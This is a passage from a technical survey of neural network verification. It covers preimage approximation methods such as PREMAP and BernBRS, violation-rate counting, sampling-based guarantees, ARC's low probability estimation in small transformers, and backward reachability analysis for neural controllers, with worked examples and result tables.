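On all three controllers, PREMAP met every target and was faster than INVPROP. Zhang and colleagues also describe it as more precise on all three, but INVPROP's outer region for the pole is tighter, at 1.119 against 1.242. On the two-input parking task, INVPROP found slightly tighter outer regions than PREMAP and found them faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's advantage on the controllers to its choice of splits, and suggest combining these splits with INVPROP's tighter bounds on hidden neurons.

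Covering more of the preimage takes more polytopes. For the pole, which has one output inequality, the number of polytopes in the inner approximation rises roughly in proportion to the target coverage. For the aircraft, which has a larger network and six output inequalities, the number rises steeply as the target approaches full coverage. To reach full coverage, PREMAP would have to split every unstable neuron, which would lead to the same exponential growth as in the exact method.

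Experiments on images test whether ReLU splits can cope with many input dimensions. The network was a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The output set was the correct label, so the inner approximation contains only inputs that provably do not fail. When every pixel could change by up to 0.07, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly labelled inputs with 247 polytopes in 131 seconds. Using the multipliers β reduced this to 40 polytopes and 29 seconds. At 0.09, coverage was 17% without the multipliers and 75% with them. Raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the input box by roughly 10⁵⁰, because the input has 784 dimensions.

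Patches, where a small rectangle of pixels can take any values and the rest of the image stays fixed, were harder. PREMAP covered all of a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image with one polytope. For a 4 × 4 patch, it covered only 43% after 678 polytopes, even with the multipliers. Corner patches could be larger before coverage dropped, probably because the network's output depends more on the central pixels.

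The verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine within five minutes whether another digit classifier was robust to pixel changes of up to 0.04. On the same problem, PREMAP took three seconds to return two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the box, based on samples. Failures, if there are any, are therefore rare in that box, but this does not prove robustness, because a small failing region could lie between the sampled points.

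### PREMAP2 and larger networks

Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, have many more ReLUs than fully connected networks used for similar tasks, and most of PREMAP's splits on them do little to tighten its approximation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* presents PREMAP2, an extension designed to make each split more effective.

After a split, PREMAP updates the bound on the output but not the ranges of the other neurons. PREMAP2 also updates those ranges. It uses the split neuron's linear bound to compute new limits on the inputs, as relaxed clipping does, and applies the same rule to the neurons in earlier layers. A forward pass then carries the improved ranges to the later layers.

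PREMAP2 also chooses neurons differently from PREMAP. Its developers tried ten scoring rules in random combinations and measured how fast the approximation improved. PREMAP's rule of dividing the samples evenly was associated with slower improvement than most alternatives. The best combinations measured how much error a neuron's relaxation adds, and three of the four scores that PREMAP2 uses also account for how strongly the neuron affects the output.

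The remaining changes save computation. Each split divides the samples between two branches, so after 10 even splits a branch has only about a thousandth of them. PREMAP2 therefore draws new samples. It also skips branches that the samples suggest are not worth refining. For example, when it builds an inner approximation, it can drop a branch in which no sample belongs to the preimage. If the sampling misses part of the preimage there, the approximation leaves out some inputs that it could have included, but it remains inside the preimage.

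On five control tasks, PREMAP2 was at least 10 times as fast as PREMAP. Both tools had to split on ReLUs, although splitting on inputs might suit some of these small problems better, so the speed-up applies only to that setting. Within a 10-minute limit, PREMAP2 also completed three times as many of the harder patch problems, which used images of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. The networks in the patch problems were small by current standards, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the patches measured between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels.

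### BernBRS: both regions in one run

PREMAP computes inner and outer approximations in separate runs, and it uses the failure set only through its final linear bounds. Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS computes both together. Before deciding whether to split a part of the input domain, it shrinks that part by working backwards from the output condition. They tested it on image classifiers and, through surrogates, on a robot controller and a text classifier.

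BernBRS requires activations that are *Bernstein polynomials*, so it does not work on ReLU networks. Training adjusts the polynomial separately for each neuron. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted sum of fixed curves on an interval, where the curves are never negative and add up to 1. Every value of the polynomial is therefore a weighted average of its coefficients, so the smallest and largest coefficients bound the activation over the whole interval without a search for its extremes. A simple calculation gives new coefficients for a shorter interval, and these give tighter bounds.

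BernBRS divides the problem into *activation patterns*, each consisting of a box of inputs and an allowed range for every neuron. It processes a pattern as follows:

1. It bounds the neurons forwards, encloses each activation between two parallel lines, and back-substitutes to get a lower and an upper linear bound for every output inequality.
2. If the bounds show that some inequality fails throughout the pattern, it *prunes* the pattern, since none of these inputs belongs to the preimage.
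3. If they show that every inequality holds throughout, it *accepts* the pattern and adds it to both the inner and the outer region.
4. Otherwise, it contracts the ranges backwards from the output condition and returns to the first step, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the pattern is still *undecided*, it splits the pattern or, when no further splits are possible, adds the part that certainly belongs to the inner region and the part that might belong to the outer one.

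We can imitate the decisions in the worked example by bounding the second ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5. The output set is y ≥ 1.8. We prune the left half of the square because the upper bound there never exceeds 1.75. We accept the box with x1 ≥ 0.95 and x2 ≥ 0.75 because the lower bound there is at least 1.8. The rest of the right half is undecided.

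In the backward step, BernBRS uses the one-term rule at each affine layer and then inverts the activations. A polynomial that rises and falls has no single inverse, so BernBRS inverts only the neurons whose coefficients guarantee that they are monotone over the current range. It finds the new limits by repeated halving and always keeps the outer end of the last interval, so stopping early cannot remove a valid input.

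### Splitting by contribution to the gap

Parallel lines make it easy to see why a pattern is undecided. The upper and lower bounds on an output inequality then have the same slope everywhere, and the gap between them is a constant. Albool and Shoukry show that it is exactly a sum over the neurons:

gap = Σ |sensitivity of the output to the neuron| × (vertical distance between its two lines)

In the worked example, the gap is 0.5 and comes entirely from the second neuron. In a larger network, the formula ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to the gap. For a smooth activation, the distance between the lines shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving a neuron's range removes about three quarters of its contribution. Halving an input's range reduces the contribution of every neuron that depends on it. BernBRS estimates both effects and makes the split with the larger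 expected reduction. This is usually an input split when the network has few inputs. When there are hundreds, each input accounts for only a small part of any neuron's range, so neuron splits tend to reduce the gap more.

Simply halving a neuron's range also works badly in high dimensions. A neuron that adds up 1,024 pixel values reaches the ends of its range only if nearly all the pixels take extreme values at once. For typical random weights, about 99.994% of inputs keep the neuron within the middle 9% of its range. If we split the range away from the middle, almost all the inputs stay on one side, and the range on that side is still much too wide.

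BernBRS confines several neurons in one step, each to within four standard deviations of its average, as estimated from samples. The few inputs outside these limits go into separate cases. Splitting each of p neurons independently into a middle range and two tails would produce 3ᵖ cases. BernBRS instead separates a neuron's tails only where all earlier neurons are in their middle ranges, which produces at most 2p + 1 cases. Together these cases cover every input, so the choice of limits affects speed but not soundness.

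### Tests on small networks and on images

Albool and Shoukry first tested BernBRS on random, untrained networks with two inputs, where they could compute the true preimage on a fine grid. In all 859 trials, every sampled input in an inner region was in the true preimage, and every sampled input in the preimage was in the outer region. They prove separately that the algorithm is sound, so these trials mainly check the program. The trials could miss an error that affects a region too small for the samples to hit.

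The regions were also close to the true ones on some of these networks, where the inner region covered at least 97% of the preimage. Coverage fell for deeper and wider networks when the number of patterns was tightly limited, but allowing 32,000 patterns brought it back to 90%.

The image tests used classifiers with 92,000 to 2.3 million parameters. Each input domain was a box around a test image, and the output set contained the outputs for which the correct label's lead was above its median in that box. The preimage therefore filled about half of the box by design. The tests measure how well the method can map a region, but the region does not consist of misclassified images.

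One kind of network was trained to keep every activation function increasing and to limit how much the square weight matrices could stretch or squash their inputs, which suits a method that inverts layers. The other kind came from certified training, which minimises the worst error that interval bounds allow around each training image. In the table, all networks have four hidden layers and the boxes extend 8/255 (about 0.031) in each direction. The inner ratio is the share of the preimage that the inner region covers. The outer ratio is the volume of the preimage divided by that of the outer region, which is the inverse of PREMAP's measure. An outer ratio near 0.5 means that BernBRS has ruled out almost none of the box.

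| Images and kind of training | Inner ratio, width 100 | Inner ratio, width 500 | Outer ratio, width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, increasing activations | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, increasing activations | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Everyday objects, increasing activations | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Digits, certified training | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Traffic signs, certified training | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
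| Everyday objects, certified training | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

On the widest networks with certified training, the inner region covers between 2% and 14% of the preimage, and the outer region is nearly the whole box. The maps therefore leave most of the input domain undecided. Width may not be the only cause. Certified training targeted changes of up to 0.004 or 0.01 per pixel on the narrowest networks but only 0.001 on the widest, where the test boxes allowed changes about 31 times as large as the training target. BernBRS was also limited to 400 splits on every network, and a higher limit might improve the results.

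The baseline was a CROWN-based method that splits only the inputs. Albool and Shoukry rebuilt it for Bernstein activations and gave it about the same running time as BernBRS. It made about 10 times as many splits as BernBRS, but it produced no inner region in any of the 108 runs and ruled out nothing in 105 of them. This was a weak baseline because the images have 784 or 3,072 inputs. The result supports splitting on neurons, which PREMAP also does on ReLU networks. Albool and Shoukry left out PREMAP and INVPROP because neither handles Bernstein activations in its published form, so there is no evidence yet on which method maps a region better. Someone who already has a ReLU network would need to train a replacement before using BernBRS, and the map would describe the replacement rather than the original network.

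## Measuring how much of the input domain fails

In the worked example, a complete verifier gives the same answer for y ≥ 1.99 as for y ≥ 1.8, because the input (1, 1) is a counterexample to both. But the failing inputs fill 10.5% of the square at a threshold of 1.8 and only about 0.5% at 1.99.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* defines the *violation rate* as the number of failing inputs divided by the number of inputs in the domain (or the ratio of their volumes, if the domain is continuous). An engineer can use this rate to rank two networks that both get an "unsafe" result from a verifier, or to check during training whether failures are becoming rarer.

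### Counting by asking a verifier twice

We can use any complete verifier to measure the volume of inputs that fail. We first check whether a given box contains any input that fails. If it contains none, the box adds nothing to the total. Otherwise, we negate the output condition and check whether the box contains any input that doesn't fail. If it contains none, the whole box fails and we add its volume. If the box contains both kinds of input, we halve it and repeat on each half.

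Suppose the failure condition is y ≥ 1.8 and we always cut along x1. The left half of the square contains no failures, and neither does the strip from 0.5 to 0.75. After two more cuts, at 0.875 and 0.9375, every point in the strip from 0.9375 to 1 fails, because y is at least 1.875 there. The violation rate is therefore between 6.25% and 25%.

Further cuts along both inputs narrow this range but never reduce it to a single value, because part of the failing region's boundary is the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 1.8, which no finite set of boxes can match exactly. The counting algorithm avoids this problem by allowing each input only a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimals, the square has 10,201 points, of which 1,166 (11.4%) fail. This is higher than the true 10.5% because many grid points lie exactly on the edges of the failing region. With three decimals, the figure is 10.6%.

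Counting the failing inputs is *#P-complete*. NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, and #P problems involve counting the solutions. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, including counting the ways to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions. The network built earlier from such a list outputs 0 exactly when its input satisfies all the conditions, so counting its failing inputs would count the solutions.

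No known algorithm can measure the failing part of the input domain quickly for every network. Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee, because an algorithm that counts failures to within a constant factor must still distinguish no failures from one, and deciding whether any failure exists is NP-complete.

In the experiments, exact counting took 196 to 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours on any network with five or ten inputs.

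### Proved limits on the rate

The volumes of the inner and outer approximations give lower and upper limits on the violation rate. In the worked example, these limits are 10% and 30% before any splitting. The limits are proven only if we also calculate the volumes exactly, which is easy for boxes that don't overlap. PREMAP's coverage figures come from samples, so they are not proven.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes both limits by dividing the input domain into boxes. The algorithm starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1, and bounds the network's output on each box with a forward method such as CROWN. If every input in a box provably fails, the algorithm adds the box's share of the domain to the lower limit. If provably no input in the box fails, it subtracts that share from the upper limit. It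 splits the undecided boxes, starting with those that have the largest share. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep valid limits, although the calculation does not account for rounding errors.

The limits converge on the true rate but may never reach it. In the worked example, the algorithm would eventually prove that fewer than 11% of inputs fail, but never that at most 10.5% do.

On a robustness problem for the aircraft network ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from census data, with one to eight inputs, and solved seven of its eight instances within an hour. Their method splits only inputs, so we can infer little from these results about its performance on images.

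### Volume is not probability in use

A violation rate of 10.5% means that 10.5% of inputs fail if every point in the square is equally likely. In practice, inputs are rarely uniform. If x2 is still uniform but small values of x1 are more common, with probability density 2(1 − x1), only 1.1% of inputs fail, even though the network and its failing region are the same. If large values of x1 are more common instead, with density 2·x1, 19.9% fail.

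The difference can be much greater for images. Nearly all the volume of a 784-pixel input domain consists of images that look like random noise, which no camera would produce. A network could fail on almost none of this volume and still fail on many of the images people give it, or the reverse.

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm can use a non-uniform distribution if there is a formula for the probability of a box, in which case it adds up probabilities instead of volumes. This lets them verify statements about groups of people, for example that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged ones. The proof holds for the distribution the user supplies, and someone still has to establish that this distribution describes the real inputs.

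### What random samples can tell

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. For y ≥ 1.8, this works well with 100 samples, since the chance that all of them miss the failing region is about 1 in 70,000. For y ≥ 1.99, the chance is

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6

so a test with 100 samples is more likely than not to find nothing. We would need about 600 samples for a 95% chance of at least one failure. For a failing region that fills a billionth of the domain, we would need about three billion.

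*The #DNN-Verification Problem* also presents CountingProVe, which combines sampling with exact counting. It cuts the domain in two so that roughly half of the sampled failing inputs fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough to count its failing inputs exactly, then doubles the count once for every cut. Each failing input has a one-half chance of being kept at each cut, so the estimate is correct on average even when the cuts are uneven.

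To get a lower limit on the rate, CountingProVe makes 350 such estimates, reduces each by about 1.4%, and takes the smallest. The probability that all 350 are too high is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Running the method on the harmless outputs gives an upper limit with the same error probability. The paper claims 99% confidence for the whole interval, but either end could be wrong, so the argument supports only about 98.4%.

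For one property of one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* reports a plain sampling test of the same network and property. Testing a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave a rate of 0.75%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. Plain sampling is therefore a strong choice when failures are not too rare and we only want to know their rate. More elaborate methods are worth the extra computation when we need a proof, when we need to locate the failures, or when failures are too rare to sample.

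### Regions with a statistical guarantee

Finding all the safe regions, or all the failing ones, is called *AllDNN-Verification*. It is *#P-hard* (at least as hard as every problem in #P) because a full list of the regions would also give the count. ε-ProVe makes the problem manageable by giving up certainty. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all of them fail, it lists the box as failing. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats, down to a minimum size.

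The guarantee comes from the same calculation as the 100-sample test. If less than 99.5% of a box were safe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs would all be safe is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 42 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of accepting any such box is below 0.1%. However, up to 0.5% of each listed box may still be unsafe, so these regions are not strict inner approximations.

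On the ACAS Xu network above, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5% of the domain. Plain sampling had estimated that 99.25% was safe, so the list omits a little of the safe area. Unlike the sampling estimate, though, it shows where the safe regions are.

Thousands of boxes are hard for a person to interpret. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) looks for a shorter list using RF-ProVe. This method runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which inputs give the chosen output. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes whose samples all give that output and tests most of them with about 1,380 new samples each. It discards any box in which a new sample gives a different output.

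The table compares it with ε-ProVe and PREMAP, whose regions are proved. In each task, the chosen output is one of the network's actions, and the target is the share of the preimage to cover.

| Task and target | PREMAP: regions, coverage, time | ε-ProVe: regions, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: regions, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 90% | 15, 90.8%, 13 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
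| Pole, 75% | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft, 75% | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Aircraft, 90% | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

RF-ProVe needed the fewest regions in three tasks and tied with PREMAP in the fourth, and it was the only method to reach the target for the aircraft. ε-ProVe was faster on the pole and the spacecraft. At most 0.3% of RF-ProVe's regions were wrong, within the 0.5% allowed. Without the second round of samples, the error rose to about 3.5% for both the spacecraft and the aircraft.

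The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Marzari and colleagues choose the number of new samples so that a bad box has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. ε-ProVe increases this number when there are many boxes, but they don't, so the chance that at least one bad box passes can be much higher than 0.1%. Their theorem on coverage also requires far more training samples than they used. With their settings, it would require more than 44,000 even for a network with a single input. The coverage figures in the table are therefore supported by sampling, not by the theorem.

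### Training a safety certificate on its own failures

Approximate regions can still be useful for finding failures to train on if a verifier checks the final result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to controllers. The certificate is a small network V that assigns a number to each state of the controlled system. The states with V ≤ 0 form the certified region. Every state in the region must satisfy the safety constraint, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, and the system must still be in the region one step later. If both conditions hold throughout the region, a system that starts there stays safe indefinitely.

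The states that break either condition are the failing inputs. The usual training method searches for them with a gradient-based attack, which finds individual points and can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, as RF-ProVe does, to list boxes of failing states. They sample from these boxes, check each sample directly, and train V on the ones that fail. Because they check every sample, a box that includes some states that don't fail only wastes samples. When they stop finding failures, they use a mixed-integer program to try to prove both conditions for every state, with a neural network model of the system's motion.

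The table shows the share of truly safe states that the certified region contains and the total time, averaged over three random initialisations.

| System | With attacks | With listed regions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9%, 219 s | 97.4%, 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3%, 5,793 s | 94.6%, 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | no certificate in 150 minutes | 61.6%, 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 45.9%, 8,326 s | 45.0%, 1,970 s |
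| Robot arm | 49.0%, 7,955 s | 69.9%, 1,732 s |

Training with listed regions was faster on every system, although this result rests on only three runs and some of the times varied widely. The certified region was clearly larger for the robot arm, about the same for the pendulum and unicycle, and slightly smaller for the pole. Clement and colleagues attribute the pole's smaller region to its curved failure boundary, which boxes approximate poorly.

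Another experiment tested whether the regions helped by replacing them with uniform random samples. On the pendulum, training took an average of 1,934 steps with random samples, compared with 1,563 with the listed regions. On the robot arm, random samples produced no certificate within 5,000 steps, whereas the listed regions produced one after about 2,100.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Some failures are so rare that random inputs will almost never reveal them, yet they may happen in a system that handles billions of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls estimating their frequency *low probability estimation*. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Both estimate how often a model picks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one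 when its input consists of random tokens.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then gives each input less weight to correct for this. In the worked example with y ≥ 1.99, we could sample only from the strip x1 ≥ 0.9, which contains every failing input, and count each failure as a tenth of one. About 5% of samples would then fail, and the chance of finding no failure in 100 samples would fall from 0.6 to 0.006. An outer approximation of the preimage is a natural place to sample from, because no failure lies outside it. There is no such region for language models, so ARC used gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely.

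*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability without having to find an example. It records the model's internal values on ordinary random inputs, fits a simple distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. ARC's main version splits each recorded set of values into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 samples yield about four billion combinations, which can include events that no sample showed.

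We can test the independence assumption on the worked example, because the outputs of its two hidden neurons are uncorrelated over the square. If we treat them as independent, the estimated probability of y ≥ 1.8 is 9.5%, close to the true 10.5%. But the estimate for y ≥ 2.4 is 0.5%, although y can't reach 2.4. The two neurons are uncorrelated but still dependent, because they can't both be near their maxima at the same input.

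ARC tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions and 256 target tokens for each distribution. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, and ARC's main extrapolation method did better than plain sampling. The importance sampling method that changes each token's probability separately did best on the smallest models, while the one that accounts for interactions between tokens did best on the larger ones.

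Importance sampling still depends on finding an input that fails. ARC describes a model that computes SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would not find one, but treating the output as random immediately gives the right probability of that output.

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a thesis that includes the same experiments, describes another deductive method, called covariance propagation. The method resembles forward bounding, but carries averages and correlations through the layers instead of upper and lower limits. After each layer, it replaces the true distribution of the neurons' values with the closest normal distribution. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution, the output of the network ReLU(x − 10) is above zero less than once in 10²³ inputs. Sampling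 could not distinguish this network from one that always returns zero, but a calculation from the distribution can.

Neither approach proves a bound on the probability. Wu acknowledges that deductive estimates often have no proven error bound. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a run that finds no examples returns zero whether the event is impossible or very rare.

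## Turning a deduced region into a confirmed vulnerability

To confirm a vulnerability, we have to find an input in the outer approximation that makes the trained network fail when run. For a controller, we may also have to trace the failure back through several time steps.

### Searching what remains

The methods described so far combine into one working procedure:

1. Contract the input domain using the failure set. If nothing remains, no input fails and the search is over.
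2. Split what remains, and drop every piece that the bounds rule out.
3. Draw candidate inputs from the surviving pieces.
4. Run the trained network on each candidate. Any candidate whose output lies in the failure set is a counterexample.
5. If a candidate does not fail, find out which neurons made the bound too loose at that input, split on them and continue.

Contraction makes each candidate more likely to be a failure. In the worked example with y ≥ 1.99, 100 random inputs from the whole square have about a 40% chance of including a failure. The linear upper bound leaves only the inputs with 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.49, which fill 17% of the square. About 2.9% of these inputs fail, so 100 random candidates from this region have a 95% chance of including a failure.

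*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) uses the term falsification for a search that only looks for a counterexample. We learn little when such a search finds nothing, but if we contract the domain first, we have at least proved that everything outside the remaining region is safe.

A harmless candidate can show where the bounds are loose. For y ≥ 1.8, the input (0.6, 0.9) remains a candidate because its upper bound is 1.85, but the network's output there is 1.5. The entire gap comes from the second neuron's upper line. Splitting on that neuron lowers the bound at this input to 1.5, which rules it out.

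The method has already proved that any candidate from an inner approximation fails, so if one turns out to be harmless, tighter bounds will not help. The likely cause is a wrongly negated requirement, a programming or rounding error, or a surrogate that behaves differently from the deployed network.

Running the faster checks first also saves time. In *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, Mangal and Păsăreanu check a classifier's robustness while it is in use. They start with forward bounds, try an attack if the bounds are inconclusive, and call an exact solver only if the attack also fails. In their two case studies, the first two checks settled most queries.

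### When the search gets stuck

Sometimes contraction returns the same box it started with, as interval contraction did at the threshold of 1.8. The remedy that takes the least computation is to use linear bounds for the whole network, which did shrink the box in that case. If linear bounds don't shrink the box either, the next step is to split it. Once a box shrinks, the method is worth running again.

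If the outer approximation is still the whole input domain, we should run the network on random inputs before concluding that the bounds are loose. If nearly all of the inputs fail, the outer approximation is about right. If few fail, the bounds are loose, and the choice of splits may be the cause. Splitting on neurons worked better than splitting on inputs in Albool and Shoukry's image tests, but for a robot with 17 inputs, their method split on inputs 99.6% of the time.

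If the inner approximation is empty, the method has not yet proved that any region fails, but failures may still exist. One remedy is to adjust the lower lines of the relaxation, as PREMAP does. Another is to start from a known counterexample and grow a box around it for as long as forward bounds can prove that the whole box fails. For example, the input (0.95, 0.2) gives an output of 1.9. If both coordinates can move by up to r, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 1.9 − 4r, so the output provably exceeds the threshold of 1.8 whenever both coordinates move by less than 0.025.

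### Tracing a controller's failure back in time

A controller acts again and again, and the state that makes a crash unavoidable may come many steps before the crash. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe one step of such a system as

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state, F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the neural network controller, ε is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and δ is the step length. We know the range of the disturbance but not its value. To trace a failure back, we find the states that lead into the forbidden region in one step, treat them as the new failure set, and repeat.

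Because of the disturbance, one state can have many possible successors. Suppose a controller moves an object along a line by one unit per step, with a disturbance of up to 0.2 in either direction, and the forbidden region runs from 4.5 to 5. The object *must* enter the region at the next step from any position between 3.7 and 3.8, and *may* enter it from any position between 3.3 and 4.2. Two steps before the region, the "may" set runs from 2.1 to 3.4 and the "must" set is empty, so no starting position makes the failure certain.

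To prove that a system avoids a forbidden region, we have to exclude every state that may reach it, so we need an outer approximation of the "may" set. To prove that a system reaches its goal, we need an inner approximation of the "must" set, the states that must reach the goal. If we compute that inner approximation for a forbidden region instead, it contains states from which the controller is certain to fail.

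An earlier outline of this work, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026), defined only the "must" set and used it for both purposes. By that definition, the object at 3.4 would not count as a threat, although a disturbance of 0.1 or more takes it into the forbidden region. The outline's calculation was safer than its definition because it let the solver choose any allowed disturbance, and so enclosed the "may" set. FABRIC, published in March 2026, defines the two sets separately.

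The distinction also affects how we confirm a failure. If we start the object at 3.4 and run it without disturbance, it stops at 4.4 and looks harmless. A counterexample from the "may" set therefore has to include the disturbance at each step as well as the starting state.

### How errors build up over several steps

The simplest way to trace a set of states back several steps is to enclose it in a box after each step. The box also contains some states outside the set, and the next step traces those back too.

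This can go badly wrong even in a system without a controller or disturbances. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and each step rotates the state 45 degrees around the origin. Going back one step from an upright square centred on the origin gives a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the original square's area. If we continue from the box and draw a new one at each step, the area doubles each time. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 256 times as large.

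Inner approximations have the opposite error. Each step drops part of the set it should keep, so after a few steps there may be nothing left.

The remedy is to analyse several steps together and draw a box only at the end. Akinwande and colleagues call this the *symbolic* approach, and the step-by-step version *concrete*. The symbolic approach is more precise, but its optimisation problem contains a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for every step, so the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. A compromise is to run the concrete version first and use its boxes to narrow the symbolic problem.

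Rober and colleagues' 2022 method keeps one box per time step, which Albool and Shoukry note can make it conservative. This may partly explain why its region for the double integrator was much looser than the one from INVPROP, which analysed all ten steps as one network.

### Shrinking the set of dangerous states

Akinwande and colleagues find the outer approximation by starting from the system's whole operating domain. They encode the controller as a mixed-integer program and enclose the nonlinear equations of motion between piecewise-linear bounds. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable from which the system may reach the target.

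These limits form a box, but the box is usually loose because the bounds on the motion must hold over the whole operating domain. The method therefore takes the box as the new domain, recomputes the bounds and solves again. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the box's volume by about 1% or less. Everett and colleagues introduced this refinement in 2023 for systems with linear motion, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones.

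They tested it on a cart (the TORA benchmark), a simple car and aircraft attitude control, going back five steps. The baseline, HyBReach-MILP, is the nonlinear version of Rober and colleagues' method. For the medium-sized controllers, the table shows the volume of the outer approximation and the time taken.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | New method, one round | New method, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
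| Cart | 0.139, 1.1 s | 0.157, 2.6 s | 0.041, 5.2 s |
| Car | 1,700, 4,981 s | 151, 55 s | 42, 125 s |
| Aircraft | 373,000, 1,903 s | 25,700, 91 s | 125, 1,060 s |

Refinement reduced the aircraft's region by a factor of about 200, but the cart's and the car's by only about 4. Part of the baseline's disadvantage comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call, because it often ran out of time and then produced looser bounds. Akinwande and colleagues do not give the true volumes, so readers can rank the methods but cannot tell how close the best one is to the exact region.

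### Finding states that are certain to reach the target

For the inner approximation, Akinwande and colleagues let samples suggest a box and then use forward analysis to check it. Their most successful version, CRISP, works as follows:

1. It spreads sample states evenly over the outer approximation.
2. It keeps the samples from which the system provably reaches the target.
3. It finds a large box inside the convex hull of these samples.
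4. It runs a forward analysis on the whole box. If every state in the box must reach the target, the box is an inner approximation. Otherwise the method samples again inside the box.

The convex hull can include a hole or a dent in the true region, and the box then fails the check. A variant called CLEAN instead looks for a large box that contains none of the rejected samples. Another, SHARP, shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward analysis succeeds.

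The baseline, BURNS, samples the whole operating domain rather than the outer approximation. On the cart, it returned regions up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but it did not check them with a forward analysis. It found no usable region for the car or the aircraft. The aircraft's state has six variables, and even 50 million samples were too sparse to locate the small set of suitable states. CRISP found a region for every controller, in about two minutes for the medium car controller and 95 minutes for the medium aircraft one. Narrowing the search to an outer approximation helps here for the same reason as at y ≥ 1.99.

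All of these inner regions lead to the goal, not to the forbidden region. The same method could map the states from which a crash is certain, but this experiment did not test that.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC follows the system forwards from its starting states for most of the time horizon, and backwards from the forbidden region for the rest. If no forward set touches the forbidden region, and the last forward set does not overlap any of the backward sets, the system is safe for the whole horizon.

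If the object on the line from the earlier example starts anywhere between −1 and −0.4, it is between 0.6 and 2.0 after two steps. The states that may enter the forbidden region within two steps lie between 2.1 and 3.4, between 3.3 and 4.2, or in the region itself. None of these overlaps with the range from 0.6 to 2.0, so the object avoids the region for four steps. The forward and backward analyses each had to cover only two.

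The table compares running times in seconds for the medium-sized controllers. A single forward analysis checks both that the system reaches its goal and that it avoids the forbidden region, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, forbidden region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 5 of 20 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Car | 3 of 50 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
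| Aircraft | 2 of 10 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

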